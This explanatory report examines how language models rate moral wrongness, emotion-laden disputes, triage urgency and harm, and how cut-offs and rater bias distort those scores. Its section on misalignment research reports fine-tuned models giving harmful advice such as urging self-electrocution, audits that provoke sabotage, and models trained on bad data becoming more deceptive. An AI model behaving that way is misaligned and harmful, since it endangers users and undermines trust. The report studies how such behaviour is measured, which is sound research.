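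GPT-4.1 mini's average rating varied across the 20 professions by 36.2 points for breaking the law and by 36.8 for depriving somebody of pleasure. It rated breaking the law close to 100 for a judge and far lower for a community organiser. For judges and some other users, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing. The widest range for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 21.7 points, also for breaking the law. Its ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied.

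The question named only an act, so on the most natural reading the user's job is irrelevant to the answer. But a model might take the question to be about the user's own conduct, and then the job could matter. Many people would think breaking the law is worse when a judge does it than when a shopkeeper does. Fourie and colleagues make a similar point about killing, which can raise different questions for a soldier in combat or a doctor caring for the dying.

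A user's identity can be relevant to a harm score. A request for the lethal dose of a drug is probably less dangerous from a pharmacist than from someone who has just described a grudge, if the pharmacist is telling the truth. But if a platform wants to know how wrong an act is in general, it should ask the model in a new conversation that contains nothing about the user.

The study can't show which profession produced the most accurate ratings, because it had no neutral condition. In trial runs, even a generic conversation led the models to assume that the user had some profession. The four opening messages also differed in their subject matter, so the topic may have influenced the ratings as much as the job did. Both models were small and don't reason before they answer, and larger models may behave differently.

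### Added emotion

In their main experiment, Saim and Jiang added an emotion to descriptions of everyday disputes. For example, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder, instead of adopting one from a shelter, and feels either joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen 3 8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The effects on two more capable models were small. Positive emotions raised GPT-5.1's ratings by 0.12 and negative ones lowered them by 0.24. Both lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ratings, positive emotions by 0.12 and negative ones by 0.17.

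Four people rated 100 of the disputes in all three versions. Their average rating rose slightly with either kind of emotion, by 0.20 for positive and 0.25 for negative, and only one of the four followed the pattern seen in most of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' bias, but four people who differed widely from one another are weak evidence for that. Because each person saw all three versions, they may also have noticed what had changed and tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

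The emotions were also probably relevant. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them. Both effects make some sense, since remorse suggests the narrator recognises a wrong and relief may suggest the narrator expected trouble. One template began with "Out of" and the emotion, which makes the emotion a motive. Cutting a daughter off from the internet out of anger is arguably a different act from doing it out of fear for her safety.

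Whether such a shift is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Remorse may lead us to blame somebody less, but it doesn't reduce the injury they caused. If a platform scores harm to the victim, remorse should change the score only if it affects what is likely to happen next.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked their own edits to the Reddit disputes more carefully. Two reviewers read 100 edited disputes, and both judged that every one preserved the core moral conflict. Even then, some edits had the narrator admit to a pattern of similar behaviour. The conflict may be the same, but a fair judge could still assign more blame to somebody who admits to having done such things before.

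### Similar ratings, different motives

A model's moral ratings can also resemble people's even when it attributes different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) studied judgements of a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales.

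Across the four situations, the models' average character ratings correlated with those of the first group of people at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation rests on only four points, so this is weak evidence of agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who stayed silent and the one who went to a newspaper almost identically. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

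| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 |

DeepSeek V3's change in character rating is close to people's, but its ratings of the whistleblower's motives differ from theirs. People thought the whistleblower was no keener to help others than the silent doctor, and they suspected more hostility. DeepSeek rated the whistleblower as much keener to help and slightly less hostile. A comparison of character ratings alone would miss this difference and make DeepSeek look like a good substitute for people. All five models rated the whistleblower as more helpful than the silent doctor.

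People who saw more hostility in the doctor gave lower ratings for moral character, and that link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Those models might therefore give too high a character rating to a doctor who reports a rival out of spite, although Wu and Dreher didn't test such a case. The ratings of character and motive also came from the same response, so the study can't show that the character rating was based on an earlier judgment of motive, in either people or models.

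The models' scores also clustered at the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum of 6 to all three questions about duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined duty score didn't vary at all among doctors who reported to the hospital or a regulator. Once a model has given one doctor the maximum, it can't give a higher score to another who risks a career to report the fraud. This clustering can also artificially weaken correlations, so it may explain some of the differences in how motives were linked to character.

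### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with people can never show that a model is responding to the quality itself. People can also make the same mistake as the model. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored romantic attraction. The model's scores correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model and the human raters both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

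Errors can also depend on who is speaking, which can't be seen in an overall agreement figure. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 themes defined by sociologists. For ten of the themes, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the interviewees, such as whether they were refugees. The errors were large enough to make groups appear to differ in ways they didn't in the interviews. A simpler program trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one theme, so the problem was mostly avoidable.

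Some qualities are easier to infer from vocabulary than others. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each of several moral themes separately, it identified only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as being about authority. In another study, which listed the themes together, it overused the authority label so much that people agreed with at most 19% of its choices. Its labels for care were much steadier. Pain and suffering have a distinctive vocabulary, but recognizing respect for authority often requires understanding how the people in a comment are related. Legitimacy is probably similar, since "the council ordered it" can describe either a lawful decision or an abuse of power. People also agree with each other less about authority than about care, so the models aren't the only source of difficulty.

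A judge can also match the labels that researchers use to validate it by relying on shortcuts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained very simple programs on four public test sets in which a judge must pick the better of two answers. The programs used only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, yet they picked the answer labelled as better in 55% to 67% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. RewardBench's designers had tried to stop judges from succeeding just by choosing longer answers, but in the finished test set the shorter answer was correct 59.7% of the time. A judge that scores 70% on such a test may therefore have learned little about quality.

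Pita suggests splitting a quality into parts, having the model quote the text that supports its answer on each part, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For a threat, the parts might be an intention to injure, an identifiable victim and a means of carrying it out. This would show which part produced a high score. A model could still quote a sentence that had little effect on its answer, so each part would need its own test with edited messages.

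### Separate scores or one impression

Splitting a quality into parts helps only if the model scores the parts separately. People often fail to do this, a tendency that psychologists have known about since at least 1920 and call the halo effect. For example, someone who likes a colleague may rate them highly for both punctuality and intelligence.

Models can show a similar pattern. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four model judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Some of this overlap is probably genuine, since a correct answer is often complete and well written too. It is harder to see why safety should correlate with the other criteria, since complete and well-written instructions for making a bomb are more dangerous than incomplete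 ones.

If all five scores repeated one overall impression, they should predict the judge's overall verdict, but they left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 when it didn't reason first. Much of the verdict therefore came from something outside the rubric or from chance. These judges are old, and the questions weren't chosen to test harm.

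The scores for completeness, correctness and style were also very consistent from question to question. That doesn't show that the judges could tell the three apart, since a judge that gave the same score for all three would be just as consistent.

Measuring a halo effect requires allowing for real overlap between the skills being scored. *LLM Judges as Raters* did this for essays by first estimating how well each essay should score, given its quality and the judge's strictness. If the judge assesses each skill separately, the differences between actual and expected scores should be unrelated across skills. If essays that score higher than expected for grammar also tend to score higher than expected for argument, the judge's assessment of one skill is probably affecting its score for the other.

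When people and models rated the same essays on the same criteria, there was no convincing evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect. An initial comparison had suggested that their effect was at least as strong as that of trained human raters. Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved the models' halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used separate judgements by default for this reason. Separate judgements take more compute, because the model has to read the item again for every criterion.

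Models can sometimes tell related qualities apart. In the hate speech study, most of them distinguished a violent comment from a call for genocide, perhaps because the questions about violence and genocide both have fairly precise meanings.

A platform could test its harm rubric on messages that should clearly score high on one dimension and low on another, such as a poisoning plan that would almost certainly fail. If a model gives that message a high score for likelihood as well as severity, the two scores probably reflect the same impression.

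## How well do urgency scores work in medical triage?

Triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care, is a good test of a model's urgency scores because emergency departments already have a standard scale and trained staff who use it every day. Hospital records also show whether a patient later went to intensive care or died, a kind of check that the studies of hate speech and stereotypes lacked.

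### The scale and the people who use it

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. The shares in the table come from the records of 180,057 patients at a Boston hospital. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the same records to study models.

| Level | Meaning | Share of patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately | 3.1% |
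| 2 | High risk, or in severe pain or distress; should not wait | 33.5% |
| 3 | Stable; will probably need several tests or treatments | 54.9% |
| 4 | Stable; will probably need one | 8.2% |
| 5 | Stable; will probably need none | 0.3% |

On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), levels 1 and 2 depend on how much danger or distress the patient is in, while levels 3 to 5 depend on how much work the patient will make for staff. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray is therefore rated more urgent than one who needs only the X-ray, even though both may be able to wait equally long. The ESI handbook sets a maximum wait only for the top two levels, as Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) note in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*. Level 1 patients should get attention immediately and level 2 patients within ten minutes.

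Trained people agree fairly well on the levels. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* cites an early Boston study in which nurses and researchers chose the same level for 77% of patients and were one level apart for 22%. Two people who assigned levels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would match 42% of the time. The same paper found a weighted kappa of 0.701 between nurses and a physician. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that counts a one-level disagreement as less serious than a larger one. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that published figures for structured triage systems range from 0.61 to 0.81. That range is roughly the most agreement with humans that can be expected of a model.

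### Missed emergencies and needless escalation

A model can rate a patient as less urgent than they are (under-triage), which may delay treatment they need, or as more urgent (over-triage), which makes other people wait. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the notes on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, where physicians had assigned the ESI levels. Weighted kappa with the physicians ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.467 for DeepSeek v3.1, so even the best model was well below the human range. All seven models over-triaged on average.

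These models date from 2025, and the comparison was a little unfair because the physicians could see the patients, while the models had only the notes. Many triage systems also build in over-triage as a safety margin, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out, so it isn't always a mistake.

Models agree with recorded triage levels much better after training on them. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on triage records from a hospital in Bordeaux, and it reached a weighted kappa of 0.718 on new patients. Some of the disagreement in Greece may therefore come from local habits that a model can't learn from a prompt, though training on nurses' records also teaches a model the nurses' mistakes.

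Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half the cases were emergencies, which the models recognized easily. They had more trouble telling patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

A model could also decide only the clear cases. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that give a probability for each triage category. The best one matched an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of real cases. But if a 5% error rate was acceptable, it could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency, and the other half could go on to a full assessment.

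Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review that isn't limited to language models, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% may partly reflect a narrower definition of under-triage.

### One level too low

The clearest example of a misleading definition comes from Nigeria. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented cases of feverish illness, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to primary health centres. For each case, the models chose whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them to hospital that day or refer them immediately. Under clinical guidelines, 100 of the patients needed immediate referral.

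A lenient measure counts an emergency as safe unless the model keeps the patient at the centre. A strict one requires immediate referral.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies handled safely, lenient measure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emergencies handled safely, strict measure | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| All 200 patients: level too low | 4 | 21 | 106 |
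| All 200 patients: level correct | 126 | 136 | 92 |
| All 200 patients: level too high | 70 | 43 | 2 |

Llama 3.1 8B rated 77 of the 100 emergencies one level too low. A delay of several hours can kill a patient with meningitis or sepsis, yet this model gets the same perfect score on the lenient measure as the other two.

The lenient score does show that Llama 3.1 8B never confused an emergency with a case the centre could treat. The model's main problem is its rater threshold. If the centre treated every "refer today" from this model as "refer now", it would catch all 100 emergencies and escalate about 33 other patients, and the model's errors would then look much like those of Llama 3.3 70B. This change would need testing on new cases, and the lenient score alone gives no reason to try it.

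The best choice also changed with the weight given to each kind of error. When missed emergencies were weighted very heavily, Gabriel and Olawuyi found that referring everybody immediately led to a lower total penalty than using any of the models. When hospitals were nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B came first, just ahead of referring everybody the same day. With a third, balanced set of weights, they rank Llama 3.3 70B first, but applying their published weights to the models' errors puts Claude first. The benchmark also contains far more emergencies than a health centre would normally see, which favours referring everybody. Both researchers work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI triage platform in health centres of this kind.

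### Details that change the level

Triage notes often include details about a patient's life, such as insurance, employment and past hospital visits. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested how 32 such details affected the ESI levels that GPT-4o-mini assigned to 220 real emergency visits. The model rated each visit without the detail, then with a favourable version of it and then with an unfavourable one. For about three-quarters of the details, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. Some details shifted the level in the same direction whether they were favourable or unfavourable, which suggests that the model was responding more to the topic than to the specific information about the patient.

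Zhang chose details that shouldn't affect the ESI level and edited out medical information, but some of that information remained. One unfavourable sentence describes a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, which a nurse could properly take as a warning of complications. The sentence about having no insurance adds that the patient delayed seeking care, so the illness may be more advanced. The favourable sentence about living near the hospital describes a patient who arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms, and that timing can matter a great deal in a stroke. A change in the level after any of these sentences might be correct.

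Other details affect how far a nurse can trust the rest of the note. If a patient needed an interpreter, the list of symptoms may be incomplete, so the nurse has reason to ask more questions and perhaps be more cautious. A history of missed appointments or a recent release from jail has very little bearing on how long someone with chest pain can wait.

Arrival by ambulance is the hardest clue to judge. GPT-4o-mini treated it as a sign of a more serious condition, as many nurses probably would. But White patients in the Boston data were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients at the same ESI level. A model that relies on this clue would therefore tend to move White patients up the queue, even if the clue is informative on average. Pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level are safer to rely on because they measure the patient's condition more directly.

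Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a study at UT Southwestern Medical Center that comes closer to showing real damage from such details. Researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked models which patient to treat first, then changed a single detail. When the detail was stigmatizing, the models moved some of the patients who would later get worse down the queue.

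The effect of a patient's sex seems to be small. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used their model, which imitates recorded triage decisions, to compare each note with a copy that changed only the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent level in the Bordeaux data and 2.2 points more likely in the Boston data. The two versions got different levels in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs and 28% of the Boston pairs, so most of the differences cancelled out. The audit shows how this model responds to records, and the researchers don't claim it shows how nurses behave.

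Sex can be medically relevant, since abdominal pain in a young woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. But that would be a reason to assign a more urgent level, and the overall shift was toward less urgent ones. When the researchers retrained the model on Boston records without any mention of sex, the gap between men and women disappeared and agreement with the recorded levels rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. The model evidently didn't need to know patients' sex to do well on average, but a few missed ectopic pregnancies could easily go unnoticed in an average.

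### Comparing two patients

A hospital could ask a model which of two patients is more urgent, instead of asking for each patient's level, and build a queue from the answers. This avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters. It also separates patients who would share a level, which matters when more than half of all patients are at level 3.

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the more urgent of two messages from patients to their doctors. It used a six-level scale, from needing emergency care to needing no care. A language model assigned most of the labels by reading a clinician's reply, so a patient whom the clinician sent to the emergency department counted as level 1. On messages from a US hospital, MedGemma 27B, a medical model, picked the more urgent message in 80% of pairs at least four levels apart,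 but in only 60% of pairs less than two levels apart. Guessing would give 50%. Training on similar pairs raised the model's figures to 92% and 72%.

The researchers also had models sort inboxes of about 30 messages and scored them on whether they put urgent messages near the top and not near the bottom. Comparing messages in pairs did better than asking directly for an urgency level in six of nine tests without extra training, and in four of five with it. That is a modest advantage for a method that needs 435 comparisons to sort 30 messages. Clinicians also find close pairs difficult, and two who compared 20 pairs of invented messages disagreed on three.

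A queue built by comparing patients' messages shows only which patients should go first. The most urgent message in a quiet inbox may be about a sore throat, so a hospital that wants to send ambulances straight to emergencies still needs an urgency level or some other fixed standard.

### When the comparisons go in a circle

If a model puts patient A before B, B before C, and C before A, no urgency scale can reproduce its answers. The first two answers require A's score to be higher than C's, but the third requires it to be lower.

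Even a careful judge can produce such a cycle. In the table, 3 is the worst score for each problem, and the judge prefers whichever patient is worse off on at least two of the three problems.

| Patient | Danger to life | Speed of decline | Pain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Patient A goes before B because of danger and pain, B before C because of danger and speed, and C before A because of speed and pain. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a cycle, so they don't rank the patients. Cycles can also arise by chance when patients are so similar that the model's answers are nearly random.

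Pokharel and colleagues counted the cycles in three small models' comparisons of 500 emergency patients. They report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − (number of cycles ÷ largest possible number of cycles)

Llama 3 8B scored 0.90, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 scored 0.84 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.82. These scores mean that about 2.5%, 4.0% and 4.5% of all groups of three patients formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a judge that picks at random.

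These cycles are weaker evidence against a single urgency scale than they may seem. With this mix of patients, a judge that always ordered patients correctly when their ESI levels differed and flipped a coin when they were the same would produce cycles in about 5% of groups, more than any of the three models did. The researchers suspect that the inconsistency isn't confined to close calls, because the share of cycles stayed about the same in larger groups of patients. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, so the share should stay the same on average whatever causes the cycles. Repeating the comparisons within each cycle, in both orders, would be more informative. Cycles due to chance would mostly disappear, and any that remained would suggest that the model is weighing several qualities against one another.

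A model can compare patients consistently from one run to the next and still produce cycles, in which it puts patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Each model ordered about 95% of pairs the same way in two separate runs, but Qwen had nearly twice as many cycles as Llama. Any method that turns the comparisons into a queue has to break these cycles, and a patient's place may depend on how it does so. Scoring patients one at a time avoids cycles only because numbers always have an order, so it will hide any inconsistency in how the model weighs different qualities.

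### Predicting outcomes and setting priorities

Agreement with nurses is a limited goal for a model, because a model that agreed with them perfectly would also miss the patients they miss. Wandl and colleagues combined 27 studies covering 510,777 patients and found that a high-urgency ESI level, usually 1 or 2, identified only about 82% of those who later went to intensive care or died, though results varied widely between studies. A model that disagrees with nurses may therefore sometimes be right.

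Models can also rank differently on agreement with physicians and on predicting outcomes. In the Greek study, DeepSeek's ESI levels were closest to the physicians', but Claude Sonnet 4 was best at predicting which patients the hospital would admit. It identified about 75% of those admitted and 76% of those sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of those admitted, even though on average it rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

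Some AI tools predict outcomes better than conventional triage. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed studies of machine learning in general. In all four direct comparisons, the AI tool was better at separating patients who became critically ill from those who didn't. The review's modelling projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more needless escalations per 10,000 visits, but no hospital has observed these results.

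Outcomes are an imperfect standard too. Wandl and colleagues note that high urgency has no generally accepted reference standard, so studies use intensive care and death as substitutes. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same evening because a nurse acted within a minute, and would count as a false alarm. If a nurse assigns a low level to a patient who then dies of an untreatable condition, that counts as a missed emergency, although faster treatment would have changed nothing. Physicians also base admission partly on available beds, and admission is supposed to be a check on the judgement of the same kind of physician.

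Even a perfect forecast of what each patient would lose by waiting wouldn't determine who should go first. The ESI puts severe pain at level 2 alongside dangerous conditions, although a patient with a kidney stone may be in agony and at little risk of dying. A model trained only to predict intensive care or death would give that patient a low priority. Whether the patient should wait depends on how much an hour of agony counts against a small risk of death to somebody else. Hospital records don't establish that, or how long a mild case should be allowed to wait while more urgent ones keep arriving. Some health systems limit the wait by requiring a reply to every message within 72 hours, however trivial.

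## What happens when a decision depends on a cut-off?

Hospital staff know roughly what to do with a patient at triage level 2, but a platform can't act on a harm score of 7 until somebody has chosen a cut-off. If the cut-off is 7, the platform will treat a score of 6.9 the same way as a 2 and differently from a 7.

### Cut-offs in misalignment research

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they usually have a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*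 (2026) explains that the rating model can give gibberish a low alignment score, so without the coherence cut-off, a model that had only become less fluent would look more harmful.

Later studies have often taken these numbers from earlier ones. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes them as established thresholds, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, kept them for a benchmark of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. But the judges in these studies answered different questions. Many of the judges' prompts open with the researcher's worry that the model might be harmful. *Semantic Containment* just asks for a rating between completely misaligned and perfectly aligned, while Domingues and colleagues ask about one behaviour at a time and describe 50 as a partial case. In the study of 12 HarmBench prompts,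 changing only the wording changed many verdicts, so a score below 30 may not mean the same thing in every study.

Results can depend even on how scores exactly on a cut-off are treated. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether such scores counted. Models favour round numbers, so a fair number of scores probably land on exactly 30 or 50. Using the probability-weighted mean instead of a single score made results near the cut-offs much more stable. But this mean requires token probabilities, which some newer models don't provide. Domingues and colleagues couldn't use GPT-6 Astra as a judge because it rejects requests for them.

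The range from 3.7% to 12.9% is wide compared with the effects researchers want to detect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. By the usual cut-offs, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. They compare this with 4.0% in an earlier study that trained a model on deliberately bad code. So a reader who sees 4% in one paper and 6% in another can't tell whether the second model is more harmful or its judge was harsher.

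Comparisons that use the same judge throughout depend less on the cut-off. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested five alignment cut-offs from 20 to 40 on the same scores from 75 training runs. At every cut-off, more than 96% of the runs showed less misalignment than before the training. The cut-off still affected the size of the change, because the training had less effect on the worst answers, those that scored below 20.

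Domingues and colleagues published more validation than most. One person labelled 425 answers without seeing the judges' scores, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. On the answers held back for testing, the average kappa over the eight behaviours was 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT. The judges agreed more with each other (kappa 0.80) than with the person. They also ranked the eight tested models in the same order. This makes the ranking more reliable than the exact rates, though judges that share a mistake would also agree on a ranking.

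A model's behaviour can change even if its measured misalignment rate is zero. Models trained on insecure code or on wrong answers to maths problems had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use. But the longer benchmark found more discrimination in the models trained on insecure code and more deception in those trained on wrong maths answers.

### Behaviour audits and moderation services

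AI companies also use cut-offs to test their own models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name, released on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. One model invents situations that might provoke a behaviour such as sabotage, then plays the user. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

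The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in their main results, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with their scores. Its agreement with them was most consistent when the scores were very low or very high. They argue that agreement at the extremes is what matters, because they use the scores mainly to decide whether a behaviour is present. That seems only partly right, because the cut-off of 7 separates their "medium" band (4 to 6) from their "high" band (7 to 10). The headline figure therefore depends on telling a 6 from a 7, which a judge could get wrong even if it never confused a 2 with a 9. The behaviour itself is also least stable in the middle of the scale. When the researchers repeated the same situation five times, the scores varied most in situations where the average was middling.

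In a more reassuring check, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared them with ordinary versions of the same models. The share of transcripts scoring 7 or above clearly separated the two versions for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as much as the instructed one.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares the scores that three models gave the same transcripts from Petri, a related auditing tool. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was between 0.63 and 0.75 for how badly the tested model behaved, but between −0.04 and 0.15 for how realistic the situation was. If an auditor discarded every transcript below some realism score, which transcripts remained would largely depend on which model did the scoring. The low agreement on realism may be partly because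 the transcripts were similarly realistic, since alpha falls when items vary little.

Moderation services sell or give away scores and leave much of the decision to the customer. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service that returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment and violence, and a yes-or-no flag. The guide doesn't give the score that triggers a flag. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic blocking decisions. It warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model.

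These scores measure the model's confidence that the content belongs in a category, not how bad the content is. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence because the model is fairly sure it shows violence. A mild but unmistakable insult could score higher for harassment than a veiled death threat. A developer who sets a cut-off of 0.9 to catch only the worst abuse may therefore flag obvious insults and miss veiled threats.

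OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model did in each category when it came out in September 2024, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the category that the model flags. The area summarises both over every possible cut-off, so a developer can't use it to work out how many innocent messages a cut-off of 0.5 would block. The area ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Rare categories tend to get lower values, which may explain some of the difference.

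### A thousand messages and a cut-off of 7

Suppose that a platform flags every message that scores above 7 for harm. Its 1,000 messages have true scores, by whatever standard the platform has chosen, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The model's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.7 and are unrelated to the true scores. If the true scores and the errors both follow a bell curve, the normal approximation gives the share above any cut-off:

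share above the cut-off = 1 − Φ((cut-off − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve to the left of z. For the true scores, z is (7 − 4) ÷ 1.5 = 2, so 2.3% of the messages, or about 23, are above the cut-off. The model's scores are more spread out because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(1.5² + 0.7²), or about 1.66, so z is 1.81 and the platform flags about 35 messages.

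Only 17 of those 35 truly exceed 7, so the platform wrongly flags 18 messages. It also misses 6 that it should flag. Errors push messages across the cut-off in both directions, but more cross upwards because far more messages lie just below 7 than just above it.

Half of the platform's flags are wrong, but readers couldn't tell this from the correlation or the overall accuracy. The correlation between the model's scores and the true scores is 0.91, which most studies would report as excellent. The platform also makes the right decision on 97.6% of messages, but harmful messages are so rare that a rule that never flagged anything would be right on 97.7%.

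About 21 of the 24 mistakes involve the roughly 87 messages with true scores within a point of the cut-off of 7. A message with a true score of 5 is flagged only if the error is more than 2 points, which happens 0.2% of the time. The chance is 8% for a true score of 6 and 24% for 6.5. The correlation depends on all 1,000 messages, and most of them are so far from 7 that a typical error doesn't change whether they are flagged.

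The number of flags is also very sensitive to the model's rater threshold. The table shows how that number changes if every score moves by half a point.

| Model's scores | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on average | 35 | 18 | 6 |
| Half a point too high | 65 | 45 | 2 |
| Half a point too low | 17 | 6 | 11 |

Half a point is about 0.3 standard deviations of the model's scores. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 moved the average score of research proposals by about that much. An ordinary upgrade could therefore nearly double or halve the number of flags without changing the 0.91 correlation with the true scores.

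Rounding can have the same effect. If the model gives only whole numbers, everything from 6.5 to 7.5 becomes a 7. The rule "7 or above" then flags about 65 messages, and "above 7" flags about 17. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found this kind of difference when they changed whether scores exactly at the cut-off counted.

Mistakes do seem to gather near real cut-offs, although real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly and a model's errors often depend on the item. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, compared its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with human labels on 320 answers. The judge caught 85% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. Another person then checked 80 answers, some chosen because they were near the cut-off. All 14 that the judge had flagged were misaligned, but so were 20 that it hadn't flagged, so it caught only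 41% of the misaligned answers in this group. The 80 also included answers from several other experiments, so closeness to the cut-off may not explain the whole drop.

### Reliability statistics at a pass mark

Educational testers have statistics that seem to estimate such errors from the scores alone, which would help a team without human labels. Zhu tested three of them on Claude Haiku 4.5's marking of science answers. One was the reliability coefficient that was 0.52 for both the model and a flawless judge. The other two are designed specifically for pass marks.

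The dependability index compares the squared distances of answers' true scores from the pass mark with those of their observed scores. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten points on each checklist as a sample from a larger pool of possible points. It estimates how often an answer's pass or fail result would match its result on the whole pool. Zhu also calculated both statistics for a judge that made no mistakes.

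| Pass mark out of 10 | Claude's decisions that were right | Dependability: Claude | Dependability: flawless judge | Livingston-Lewis: Claude | Livingston-Lewis: flawless judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
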